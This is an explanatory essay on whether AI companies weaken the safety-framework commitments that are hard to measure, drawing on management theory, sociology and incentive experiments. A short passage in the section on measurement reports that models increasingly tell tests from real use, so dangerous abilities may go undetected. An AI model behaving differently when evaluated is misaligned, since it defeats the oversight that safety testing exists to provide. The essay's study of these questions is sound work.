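# Do companies drop the safety goals they cannot measure? Evidence from management research and AI safety pledges

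## What it means for a safety promise to be hard to measure, and to erode

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have publicly promised to keep those systems from causing catastrophes. Some of these promises are easy to check. If a company promises to publish a report every six months, anyone can see whether it came out on time. If the company promises to keep catastrophic risk low, outsiders cannot check, and its own staff may not be able to either, because no instrument measures the risk and nobody has agreed on a figure for "low".

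According to a familiar idea in management, organisations look after what they can measure and neglect the rest. If this is true of AI companies, promises about risk should weaken before promises about reports. But a company can also drop a promise because keeping it costs too much, or because the promise was badly drafted. It may even loosen a promise because outsiders can measure it.

### Legibility

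Legibility, a term the political scientist James C. Scott made familiar in *Seeing Like a State* (1998), is how easily someone far from the work can see and compare what is going on. Scott's opening example is forestry in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony, where officials managed state forests for one quantity, the timber revenue they could take each year. To estimate it, the forester Johann Gottlieb Beckmann had assistants walk abreast through a sample plot with coloured nails, one colour for each of five sizes of tree. They tagged every tree with a nail, then counted the trees of each size by subtracting the nails left over from the number they had started with. Foresters used work of this kind to build tables that let an official estimate the yield of a whole forest without leaving his office. The tables left out the fodder, thatch, fruit and medicines that peasants took from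 the same woods.

The foresters then replanted the forest to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush and planted Norway spruce or Scotch pine of the same age in straight rows. The first crop was a great commercial success, but the second grew badly, and Scott quotes an estimate of a 20 to 30 percent loss of production. The damage took about a century to become plain because a crop could take eighty years to mature. The first spruces had been living off soil that the old mixed forest had built up. Nobody had decided that soil was unimportant, but the accounts left it out, and its loss eventually reduced production, the one quantity the officials cared about.

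Scott finds the same pattern in large commercial firms as in state bureaucracies, except that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". He grants that any administration has to simplify, but he objects to plans that leave no room for what they omit.

Executives and investors at an AI company are in a similar position to the official with his tables. A dashboard can show them revenue, users, benchmark scores and launch dates. A safety researcher who spends three months becoming fairly confident that a model cannot help anyone build a weapon improves none of those figures, and perhaps delays the launch. Legibility pressure is the resulting push to favour work whose results show up as numbers, deadlines or finished products. It could leave safety work short of staff. It could also reshape the work to fit the dashboard, as the foresters reshaped the forest, so that a team reports how many tests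 it ran and how many dangerous requests the model refused, regardless of how well those counts reflect the risk. The analogy is limited because an AI company is much smaller than Prussia, and its chief executive can ask researchers about their work directly.

### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

Most of these promises are in documents called safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines these as risk management policies that outline how AI companies intend to keep the potential risks of their most advanced systems at an acceptable level. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, an organisation that studies how to test AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company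 policy appeared that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

The practice spread after an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed a set of voluntary commitments. According to AGORA's copy of the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy a model at all. They promised "sufficient resources" for this work but gave no figure. They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why. The text ends by stating that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

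Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve with a published framework: the three above and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. Governments have since built on these frameworks. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that developers face a fine of up to $1 million each time they violate their own framework, although the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to define risk tiers that "are measurable".

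Most frameworks rely on if-then commitments, which are promises of the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y before going further". The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives an example in which the threshold is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical or biological weapon. If a model reaches it, the company may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent determined users from extracting such advice. The company must also guard the model's weights (the learned numbers that constitute the model) so closely that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. A company that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor store it. To avoid discovering the ability too late, the company acts when tests suggest that the threshold is near.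 People can agree to the promise whether they think such models are imminent or will never come, because it requires little until the condition is met.

An if-then commitment is thus an attempt to turn "keep catastrophic risk low" into something easier to check, like "publish a report every six months", and it partly succeeds. Nine of the twelve policies contain capability thresholds and eight contain conditions for halting development, by METR's count, but most of the thresholds are described in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level for biology is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, and two careful people could disagree about whether a given model offers it. Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds for their "important flexibility". Only xAI and Magic relied heavily on benchmark scores.

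### Why safety resists measurement

Safety work is meant to prevent disasters, but the absence of disasters is weak evidence that it is working. Suppose for simplicity that a company's systems have a constant yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If that chance is one in a hundred, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90 percent. If it is one in a thousand, the probability is about 99 percent. Ten years without a catastrophe therefore does little to distinguish a company from one that is ten times safer. It would take roughly 300 such years to rule out the one-in-a-hundred risk with 95 percent confidence. By contrast, the downsides of safety work, such as a delayed launch, are visible in the quarter they occur.

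Older industries can measure safety across many flights or reactors, using a record of accidents and near-accidents. The worst outcomes in AI have no such base rate. Stelling and colleagues point out that some potential harms could be irreversible or global, which removes the feedback that let aviation and nuclear power improve gradually. They add that AI abilities may emerge quickly and unpredictably. A record compiled on last year's models may therefore be a poor guide to this year's. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from established risk management, every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. Kasirzadeh's *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024) lists six measurement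 difficulties of this kind, including the lack of a defined upper bound for the top level of Anthropic's risk scale.

Some of the vagueness is avoidable, though. The median score in the Stelling assessment was 18 percent, but a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. Difficulty of measurement cannot excuse the whole gap, because at least one company already followed each of those practices.

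The remaining option is to test the model directly, but the results are ambiguous. According to the Carnegie Endowment, settling whether a model helps people make weapons would require recruiting capable people with no relevant expertise, giving them equipment and the model, telling them to make and release a weapon, and comparing them with a control group that lacks the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators use stand-ins, ranging from laboratory tasks with harmless materials to quizzes on biology. A quiz is far easier than a weapons project, so a model that fails it is probably safe in this respect, but passing shows little about whether the model could help someone make a weapon. Results can also be wrong because clumsy prompting hides an ability or because the model has memorised the answers.

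More capable models have made the problem worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. In 2025, several developers announced either that a new model had set off an early warning or that they "could not rule out" that it had crossed a threshold, and they applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic later called this condition a "zone of ambiguity". In this zone, it is unclear whether the "if" in an if-then commitment has been met, so someone at the company has to decide.

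### Six forms of erosion

Erosion is any weakening of a commitment. The term does not imply criticism, since a company can have good reason to weaken a bad promise. Erosion takes six forms. The examples of the first five come from wording that Zhu (2026) collected in *Silent Revision* from successive versions of the frameworks.

- Removal: Anthropic's earlier policy contained the sentence "In the security context, we will delete model weights", and version 3.0 has nothing in its place.
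- Softer wording: Meta's rule for a model at its "high" risk level changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".
- Loss of a number, or de-quantification: Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" the pace of 2020 to 2024; the new version refers only to "historical rates".
- Relocation: Anthropic's plans for security audits left its main policy, and the nearest surviving text is a more general passage in a separate compliance document.
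- A substitute measure: at the end of 2025 xAI's criterion for acceptable risk in deployment was a dishonesty rate below one in two on a single benchmark, MASK, with others to follow.
- Loss of staff and time: a company that promised "sufficient resources" at Seoul can halve its safety team without altering a word.

A reader can find a removed commitment or a missing number by comparing two versions of a document. A commitment moved elsewhere is harder to find, because the reader has to know where else to look. A substitute measure is harder to recognise as erosion, because the commitment becomes more precise even though it covers less of the goal. Researchers who study only documents will miss the loss of people, because it doesn't appear in the text.

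### Four explanations

Neglect weakens a safety commitment without anyone deciding against safety, much as the foresters Scott describes lost sight of what they did not measure. Executives attend to what they can see, staff notice this, and a commitment without a measure loses its staff and then its meaning. If this is what happens, unmeasured commitments should fade first, and without any announcement, because the company has not noticed the change. Commitments to reports, dates and scores should survive and perhaps multiply. An unmeasured commitment should usually lose staff before its wording changes.

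The escape account predicts nearly the reverse. A precise commitment binds a company because outsiders can show that the company has broken it, while a vague one can stay in the document indefinitely without constraining anything. California can also fine companies for violating their own frameworks, which gives them another reason to prefer vague language. If this account is right, companies should replace numbers, deadlines and flat prohibitions with qualified phrases, and these changes should cluster shortly before a new model would have triggered the old rule. Tracking what happens to the numbers is therefore a good way to tell escape from neglect, since numbers should outlast the verbal promises around them under neglect but disappear first under escape.

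Safety commitments may erode for reasons that have little to do with measurement. Strong security, long testing and delayed releases are expensive, and a company that pays for them alone may lose ground to rivals that do not. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies define acceptable risk relative to their competitors, which could let standards fall across the whole industry. If cost and competition drive erosion, expensive commitments should erode whether or not anyone can measure them, and cheap ones should last even when they are precise. The timing should depend on rivals' releases and the company's own finances. This account is hard to separate from escape, because an expensive promise constrains a company most when it is also precise. Cheap but precise promises, such as a report due by a set date, and expensive but vague ones, such as a promise to invest in research, can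 help distinguish the two explanations.

Companies usually explain changes to their safety commitments as learning. They wrote the first frameworks before anyone had much experience of applying one, and the Seoul text states that approaches "may evolve" with the science. The Carnegie Endowment counted this kind of experimentation among the benefits of if-then commitments. A company that is learning should tighten some commitments as it loosens others, and should give reasons specific enough for an outsider to judge. But a company escaping a commitment will offer reasons too. Stelling and colleagues warn that without a log of changes and a justification for each, observers cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. Companies do leave some changes out of their own accounts of a new version.

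A small change at Microsoft shows that a single case can leave the explanation open. The company's first framework promised an explicit discussion every six months of how the document might need to improve. The February 2026 version changed the interval to at least every twelve months. Neglect and cost both explain this poorly, because the promise was countable and keeping it took few resources. Escape fits partly, since Microsoft now has fewer deadlines to miss. Microsoft also gave a reason, as learning requires. Its change log, which Zhu quotes, mentions "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", and the European code does call for a review at least every twelve months. But Microsoft did not say in that entry that it was loosening the promise, and a legal minimum does not explain why it stopped doing more than the minimum.

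## Theory: why effort and attention move to what can be measured

Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975, updated in 1995) is the best-known statement of the neglect explanation in management research. Kerr argued that people find out which activities bring rewards and then do those activities, or pretend to, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Universities, for example, hope that professors will teach well but promote them almost entirely for their research, so a professor who cuts corners on teaching is responding sensibly.

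Kerr blamed the folly partly on managers' fascination with "objective" criteria and on their habit of rewarding whatever is most visible. He also allowed that some people who hand out rewards may be hypocrites, getting the behaviour they want while claiming to want something else. One of his political examples is closer to avoiding specific goals than to neglecting them. Voters hope that candidates will explain what a programme will cost and who will pay for it, but they tend to punish candidates who do, so candidates learn to talk about goals too vague to offend anyone.

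These cases do not show how strong a reward should be, or when an organisation should offer none. *On the folly of hoping for A* (2008) argues that the accounting research after Kerr narrowed "reward" to incentive pay, as if measuring and paying were enough to produce the behaviour an organisation wants. The main economic model of the problem is also about incentive pay, but it usually implies that organisations should offer less of it.

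### The multitask model

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom, in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), started from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers paid by test scores to drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the test doesn't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom used a model to work out when the critics would be right.

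The simplest version has an employer, a worker and two tasks. The worker chooses how much effort to put into each, t₁ and t₂. The employer cannot see effort, but has a noisy measure of the first task, x = t₁ + error, and no measure of the second. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus of a₁ for each unit of x. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in earlier work that a straight-line bonus like this is the best contract when a worker adjusts her effort continuously and can see how she is doing.

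The worker does some of each task without any bonus, as most teachers would. Standard models of incentive pay leave out this unpaid effort, which matters here because a bonus can reduce it. The tasks are also substitutes, meaning that doing more of one makes the other more burdensome, because time and attention are limited.

The worker adds effort to the measured task until the burden of one more unit equals the bonus for it. Extra effort on the unmeasured task earns her nothing, so she stops there as soon as it becomes a burden. If the employer raises the bonus slightly, she does more of the measured task and has less time left. The last of her effort on the unmeasured task then becomes a burden, so she drops it. For each unit of effort she adds to the measured task, she takes C₁₂/C₂₂ units away from the unmeasured one.

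The employer therefore gains less from the bonus than the measure suggests. An extra unit of measured effort brings in B₁, but the employer loses B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ on the other task. The bonus also makes the worker's pay depend partly on luck, because the measure is noisy, and she needs compensation of ½·r·a₁²·s² for bearing that risk. The employer should raise the bonus until the gain from raising it further only just covers the added costs of effort and risk. The result is

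a₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r·s²·(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

where

- a₁ is the bonus per unit of measured output;
- B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task;
- C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more burdensome as the worker does more of it;
- C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task adds to the burden of extra effort on the other, and is positive when the tasks compete for time;
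- r is the worker's aversion to risk, and s² is the variance of the error in the measure.

If the tasks did not compete, C₁₂ would be zero and the formula would simplify to B₁/(1 + r·s²·C₁₁), the standard result for a single task.

### A worked example

Suppose that without a bonus, the worker would put one unit of effort into each task. Let C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, C₁₂ = 0.5 and r·s² = 1, and let both tasks be equally valuable, with B₁ = B₂ = 1. The formula then gives a best bonus of (1 − 0.5)/(1 + (1 − 0.25)) = 0.5/1.75 = 2/7. Each unit of bonus adds 4/3 units of effort to the measured task and removes 2/3 of a unit from the other. The last column of the table gives the total value of both tasks minus the worker's costs of effort and risk.

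| Bonus | Effort on measured task | Effort on unmeasured task | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2/7 | 1.38 | 0.81 | 2.10 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 0.33 | 1.50 |

A bonus of 1 pays the worker the full value of her measured output. Her measured effort more than doubles, but her effort on the unmeasured task falls by two-thirds. A manager who looked only at the measure would think the bonus a success, although the arrangement is worth less than a plain salary with no bonus. Even the best bonus adds only about 5 percent to the net value of a plain salary.

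If the unmeasured task is worth twice as much, so that B₂ = 2, the top of the formula becomes 1 − 1 = 0 and the best bonus is zero. Measuring the other task more accurately doesn't change this, because accuracy affects only the bottom of the formula.

These results depend on the tasks competing. If effort on one made the other easier, with C₁₂ = −0.5, the best bonus would rise to 6/7 and effort on the unmeasured task would rise to about 1.57. Some safety work may be like this. An engineer who studies why a model ignores instructions may learn something that also improves the product, so rewarding product improvements would encourage some safety work too. A three-month investigation that can only delay a launch competes more clearly with product work.

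### Why the model does not predict erosion by itself

The worker neglects the unmeasured task because her employer pays too much for the measured one. An employer who values both tasks has good reason not to do this, so the model doesn't prove that organisations neglect what they cannot measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom advise that employer to weaken the incentive, and sometimes to remove it. In one version of the model, a homeowner hires a builder whose courtesy and care nobody can measure, and the job is worthless without them. If the builder can shift attention freely between care and speed, any bonus for finishing on time makes the builder put all of it into speed. The best contract has no such bonus, even for a builder who doesn't mind risk.

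Some firms seem to behave this way. When Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote, chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90 percent of sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. In the model, this is because franchisees own the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, and so look after it anyway, whereas a manager on commission might run it down. In electronics, researchers had found that difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own sales staff instead of using independent agents. Holmstrom and Milgrom found these patterns in other people's data after the fact, so the patterns fit the model but are not a strong test of it.

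Besides weakening incentives, an employer can restrict what people do. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that restrictions are most useful where performance is hard to measure, and they see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a reasonable response to that difficulty. An if-then commitment looks like such a restriction. It blocks the rewarded activity, releasing the model, until the safety work is done, rather than rewarding anyone for safety. A company that valued safety but could not measure it would therefore have reason to adopt one.

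The employer can also split the work. In another version of the model, two identical workers share many tasks. The best arrangement gives one worker the tasks that are hard to monitor, with weak incentives and a lighter load, and gives the other the tasks that are easy to monitor, with strong incentives. A separate safety team on a steady salary, alongside a product team with launch targets, fits this pattern. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that some tasks cannot be separated, such as producing a lot and producing it well. Similarly, whoever decides whether to launch an AI model has to weigh revenue and risk together. The same person usually sets the safety team's budget, so splitting the jobs moves the multitask problem up to the chief executive.

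To explain erosion, the theory needs a further premise about that person. The usual one is that chief executives themselves work for investors, who reward what they can see. In the example, a leader with no stake in the unmeasured task (B₂ = 0) would choose a bonus of 4/7, twice the best bonus. Effort on the unmeasured task then falls by more than a third, to about 0.62, but it doesn't reach zero because the worker still cares about the task. Reaching zero would take a bonus of 1.5, which is more than the measured output is worth. On this premise, safety work should shrink but not disappear, as long as the same people stay. A leader could cut it further by replacing them or taking away their computers, which the example leaves out.

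Jeremy Stein's *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (1989) argues that managers can face pressure to inflate current earnings at the expense of later ones even when investors aren't fooled. Investors in Stein's model know that companies have hidden ways to do this, correctly guess how much they do it, and discount the reported earnings accordingly. A manager who refused would still suffer the discount, because investors would assume that she had inflated her earnings too.

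A more serious difficulty is that investors might give safety little weight even if they could measure it perfectly, because most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company. In that case, B₂ is low for that reason, and the right explanation is cost and competition rather than the lack of a measure. A credible public measure of safety would help to separate the two explanations. If investors began to reward companies that scored well, the lack of a measure had been part of the problem, but not if they ignored the scores.

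The premise also assumes that investors can discipline the leader. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so other shareholders cannot remove him over a quarter's results. He therefore did not have to give in to investor pressure when Meta loosened its rule for high-risk models, though he may still have cared about the share price or about rivals. The premise is weakest in a company like this, so if safety commitments erode just as fast there as at other companies, investor pressure is a poor explanation.

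### Promises that organisations do not inspect

Economists usually attribute a missing measure to the nature of the task, but some sociologists think organisations help to keep it missing. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations have many departments, policies and programmes with little visible connection to their work because outsiders expect them. A firm without a safety department looks negligent to courts, insurers and its own staff. "No Smoking" signs protect a firm from a charge of negligence whether or not anyone enforces them.

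The structures that outsiders expect an organisation to have often conflict with its daily work, and close inspection would create a record of the conflict. Organisations therefore decouple the two by leaving the work to professionals with little supervision, stating goals vaguely, and avoiding data on results. In Meyer and Rowan's examples, hospitals count patients treated and try to ignore cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement. Accreditors and boards of trustees also find inspection unsettling, so they go along with this and take credentials at face value.

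Meyer and Rowan thought that how hard an output is to evaluate can change. They noted that American schools once provided specific training and answered to strict standards of efficiency. Over time the schools came to provide something vaguer, and certificates replaced the standards. AI safety frameworks may be vague partly for a similar reason. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies fell well short of practices their rivals had already adopted. The difficulty of measuring risk cannot explain that gap, but a preference for avoiding inspection could.

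A company can decouple policy from practice without committing fraud. Staff who believe in the official goal often make things work informally, and Meyer and Rowan thought that trusting them might be the best way to get their full effort. A safety team that no executive checks could be doing excellent work. Decoupling can also be unintentional. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, drew on 359 interviews inside and around 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons, some intentionally and some not. The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a similar account of how NASA came to accept a growing risk before the Challenger disaster.

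In Meyer and Rowan's account, promise and practice have little to do with each other, but Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that one can strengthen as the other weakens. In his view, organisations that face groups with incompatible demands can satisfy one group with talk, another with decisions and a third with action. Talk can also compensate for action in the opposite direction. For example, a company that has just published an ambitious safety policy may find it easier to launch a risky product, because the policy has already reassured the people who would have objected.

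Outside evaluation reduces the mismatch between what organisations say and what they do, but doesn't eliminate it. Brandtner (2021) compared a survey of how nonprofits were actually managed with about five million words from their websites. Evaluation kept organisations from embellishing, but mismatches between talk and practice were still common. They were especially common among organisations with tangible missions, and a theory based on unmeasurable goals would not predict this. Ratings also led some organisations to play down management practices they had. A study of safety frameworks could therefore underestimate what a company does as well as overestimate it.

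### Keeping the promise and missing the goal

A company can also do everything it promised and still fail to make anyone safer. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), described this as a gap between means and ends and distinguished it from the older gap between policy and practice. They argued that demands for accountability were closing the older gap and making the gap between means and ends more common and more important. An organisation that tries to monitor work whose effects are unclear develops a more complicated structure, constantly reforms itself, and often diverts resources from its core goals. In a companion study of American nonprofits, *Decoupling revisited* (2012), Bromley, Hokyu Hwang and Powell distinguished symbolic adoption of a policy from symbolic implementation.

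AI evaluations are an obvious example. A company may promise to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and run every test on time. If the test is a quiz the model has partly memorised, or the model recognises that it is being tested, the company will have kept its promise but learned little about the danger. The same is true if a company keeps a model's dishonesty rate on one benchmark below its chosen limit, but dishonesty on that benchmark has little to do with the disasters the limit is supposed to prevent.

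*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) argues that responding to broken promises with stricter ones can make the other gap worse. The paper is about voluntary sustainability standards, such as labels for fair-trade coffee and responsibly caught fish. Buyers cannot see how a distant farm treats its workers, and poverty has many connected causes. The people who run a standard try to prevent cheating with specific rules, strong incentives and uniform practices, since these are easy to check. But uniform rules fit badly where circumstances vary. Many standards ban child labour outright, and farmers told critics of one scheme that enforcing the ban could lower a family's income and so make its children less likely to go to school.

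Wijen's argument is conceptual, and the farmers' complaint is an example that does not show how often such rules backfire. Of the studies he cites on these standards, some find a benefit, while others find a small effect, none, or a negative one. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) still urged researchers to shift from studying whether companies carry out social programmes to studying what the programmes achieve. But the trade-off is plausible for AI, where causes are hard to identify and conduct is hard to observe. Fixed thresholds make it easier to catch a company that breaks its promise, but they may also commit the company to a test that no longer suits next year's models.

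Wijen's partial remedies are to design key rules with the whole system in mind, to get companies to adopt the goal as their own, and to allow special rules for particular settings. All three require trust in the company's judgement. Flexible wording in a safety framework could therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty or a way to avoid keeping the promise, and readers cannot tell which from the wording alone.

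### Turning qualities into numbers

The multitask model gives employers a good reason to measure safety. Suppose the employer in the worked example gets a measure of the second task that is as noisy as the measure of the first, with independent errors. The best bonus is now 0.4 on each task. Effort on both rises to about 1.27, and net value increases from 2.10 to 2.27. Even a noisy measure helps, provided it tracks the effort the employer cares about and nobody has an easier way to raise the score.

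Michael Power doubted that proviso. His book *The Audit Society* (1997) is about the spread of auditing in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. The quality of a lecture or a diagnosis rarely leaves a clear trail, so auditors examine the organisation's own systems of control, and the organisation produces the documents they need. Power described two ways this can go wrong. Staff may keep the audit at a distance and carry on as before, which is decoupling again. Or the audit may colonise the work, so that professionals come to value what they can document. Psychologists and accounting researchers have since studied a related effect, surrogation, in which people treat a measure as if it were the goal it stands for.

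A safety team might produce a report for every launch while the real decisions happened elsewhere. Or it might come to prefer projects that end in a score, and neglect a worrying observation that no test captures. The second outcome would be harder to notice, because the team's documents would match what it did.

Putting a number on something also lets people compare it with different things, whether or not the number is accurate. In *Commensuration as a Social Process*, Espeland and Stevens (1998) use "commensuration" for the comparison of different things by a common metric. They treat it as a form of power and examine what is at stake when people declare something incommensurable. Wendy Espeland had studied such a case in Arizona, where a proposed dam would have flooded much of the Yavapai reservation at Fort McDowell. Federal planners could put a price on the land, but the Yavapai refused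 to treat it as something that had a price.

The Seoul commitments ask companies to say which risks they would deem "intolerable", which is similar to the language the Yavapai used. An intolerable risk is one that a company will not accept, whatever the benefit. Once the company expresses the same risk as a probability, an executive can compare it with the expected profit from a launch, or with the danger of letting a less careful rival launch first. The company might estimate the probability honestly, and outsiders could use the number to compare companies and hold them to a limit. But using a number also turns a prohibition into a trade-off, and whoever chooses the metric gains influence over the result.

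*The Sociology of Quantification* (2018), a review of books from at least four disciplines, found plenty of good work on such questions but only mixed signs that a coherent field was forming. The research is better at describing how numbers change organisations than at estimating how often they do.

### What each theory predicts for a safety promise

| Theory | The promise and the work behind it | Numbers |
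|---|---|---|
| Holmstrom and Milgrom, with leaders who value safety | Both last; the company protects safety work with weak launch incentives, separate teams and firm rules | Few rewards depend on them |
| Holmstrom and Milgrom, with leaders judged on measured results | Staff and time shrink; the model has no role for wording | Measured outputs grow |
| Meyer and Rowan | Wording stays but is vague; practice goes its own way | Data on results disappear |
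| Brunsson | Promises may grow stronger as practice weakens | No clear prediction |
| Bromley and Powell | The company does what it said, with uncertain effect, and keeps revising its procedures | Monitoring grows |
| Power | Checkable procedures take the place of the original goal | Audits and records multiply |
| Espeland and Stevens | Prohibitions become trade-offs | A common scale replaces separate judgements |

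The theories disagree most about what happens to numbers. Power's account and the multitask model with leaders under pressure both imply that numbers will survive and spread while harder-to-measure goals fade, as the neglect explanation requires. Meyer and Rowan expect organisations to drop numbers that would reveal a poor result, which is closer to the escape explanation. Both predictions could be true of different numbers. A company might publish more counts of tests run and training hours completed, which almost never make it look bad, and drop the one figure that could stop a launch. A tally of safety commitments should therefore separate numbers that describe activity from numbers that trigger an obligation.

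The theories also disagree about whether more measurement would help. In the multitask model, a noisy measure of safety is a clear improvement. Wijen and Power suggest that it may increase compliance but undermine the goal. Whether it helps depends on how easily people can raise the score without reducing the risk. A company could investigate this before tying pay or launch decisions to a new test, for example by asking a separate group to raise the score by any means and then checking whether the AI model had become safer by other standards.

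Decoupling is especially poor at explaining why a company would weaken a promise in public. If words and practice have little to do with each other, the easiest course is to leave the words alone and quietly ignore them. Yet Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all changed their wording publicly, so critics could compare the versions. One possible reason is that breaking a written promise had begun to have consequences. A company that ignores its framework in California now risks a fine, and employees or journalists anywhere can expose a broken promise. If that is the reason, we would expect companies to leave most vague promises in place while their practice drifts away from them, and to rewrite mainly the precise promises that outsiders have become able to enforce.

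## Experiments on measures, pay and neglected tasks

The multitask model predicts that a bonus for measured work will draw effort away from unmeasured work if the two compete for a person's time. This is awkward to test because a researcher has to measure the neglected task while the people doing it believe that nobody is.

### Quantity and quality in Chinese factories

For *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2015), Hong, Hossain and colleagues hired secret inspectors to measure the quality of factory work. Between 2009 and 2012 they studied 126 workers in five factories in Fujian province, who did simple jobs such as packing alarm devices and fitting parts into clock modules. Managers recorded how much each worker produced, but checked at most 5 percent of the products for quality and did not record who had made the faulty ones. The inspectors checked every product, out of the workers'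 sight, and counted each worker's mistakes hour by hour.

A session usually lasted three days. After a baseline period, half the workers received a letter offering a bonus for every unit they produced above an hourly target. The target was on average 24 percent above normal output, and the bonus came to about 40 percent of basic pay. The other half received a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The two groups then swapped.

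With the bonus, workers produced 16 percent more per hour than with the encouraging letter alone. Their average defect rate rose from 1.2 percent to 1.6 percent, an increase of about a third. The estimated increase is 72 percent when each worker is compared with herself on a logarithmic scale, which gives a lot of weight to hours that go from no defects to a few. By either estimate, workers made more sound products per hour with the bonus than without it. Whether the employer lost out therefore depends on what a defect costs, and a badly packed clock costs little.

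Hong and colleagues found that quality fell only when workers' pay depended on quantity. The encouraging letter raised output by about 9 percent over the baseline, and they found no significant change in defect rates when they compared each worker with herself.

The loss of quality was also confined to the three factories that paid a flat hourly wage, where the bonus raised output by 29 percent and the defect rate by 97 percent. In the two factories that already paid by the piece, output rose by less than 4 percent and defects did not rise significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already producing about as much as they could. In their model, such workers have also moved some effort away from quality before any bonus arrives, so the small change is consistent with earlier neglect of quality. By the same reasoning, one more launch bonus might do little further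 harm to safety work at a company that already rewards product launches heavily, because most of the harm would have happened earlier.

### When the employer can see the neglected task

Most earlier studies had found a weaker trade-off than Hong and colleagues did, or none. In *Carrots that Look Like Sticks* (Al-Ubaydli, Andersen and colleagues, 2012), workers on a piece rate produced better work than workers on a flat wage. Hong and colleagues think the results differ mainly because workers in most of the earlier studies knew that somebody could see the quality of their work, even if nobody paid for it. Two members of the team had previously offered a similar bonus in one of the same factories, for jobs whose quality managers could observe, and quality did not fall.

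Chetty, Saez and Sandor found the same thing within a single task, refereeing papers for an academic journal. When the journal paid referees to meet a deadline, they sent their reports sooner. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew their names, were as good as before, but their reports to the papers' authors, who did not know their names, became slightly shorter.

An employer may not need a formal measure of unpaid work if observing it is enough to protect it. Fehr and Schmidt (2004) tested this in *Fairness and Incentives in a Multi-Task Principal-Agent Model* with students in Munich, half of whom played employers and half employees. Over ten rounds, each employer met ten different employees anonymously, which produced 330 contract offers. An employee chose an effort level from 1 to 10 on each of two tasks, and the employer earned ten times the product of the two levels. Ten units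 of effort therefore earned the employer 250 tokens if split evenly, but only 90 if split nine and one.

The employer could see both effort levels, but an enforceable contract could mention only the first. She had two options:

- a piece-rate contract, with a fixed wage and a set payment for each unit of effort on the first task;
- a bonus contract, with a fixed wage and an announced bonus that she was free not to pay.

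Bonus contracts did much better than piece rates in the experiment. Employers earned an average of 237 tokens from a bonus contract and 67 from a piece rate, and employees earned more under bonus contracts too. Under piece rates, employees put an average of 8.95 units of effort into the first task and 2.75 into the second, and by the last two rounds effort on the second task had fallen to the minimum of 1. Under bonus contracts, total effort was about the same, but employees divided it almost evenly. Purely selfish players would have made the bonus contract worthless, because the employer would keep the bonus, the employee would expect this, and both efforts would stay at 1. The piece rate would still have got the first task done.

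The employers seem to have understood this early. More than 70 percent offered a bonus contract in the first round, and 81 percent of all offers were of this kind. Most employers therefore chose to give up the enforceable measure and rely on their own judgement. This is evidence against the simplest form of the neglect explanation, in which managers reward things just because they can count them.

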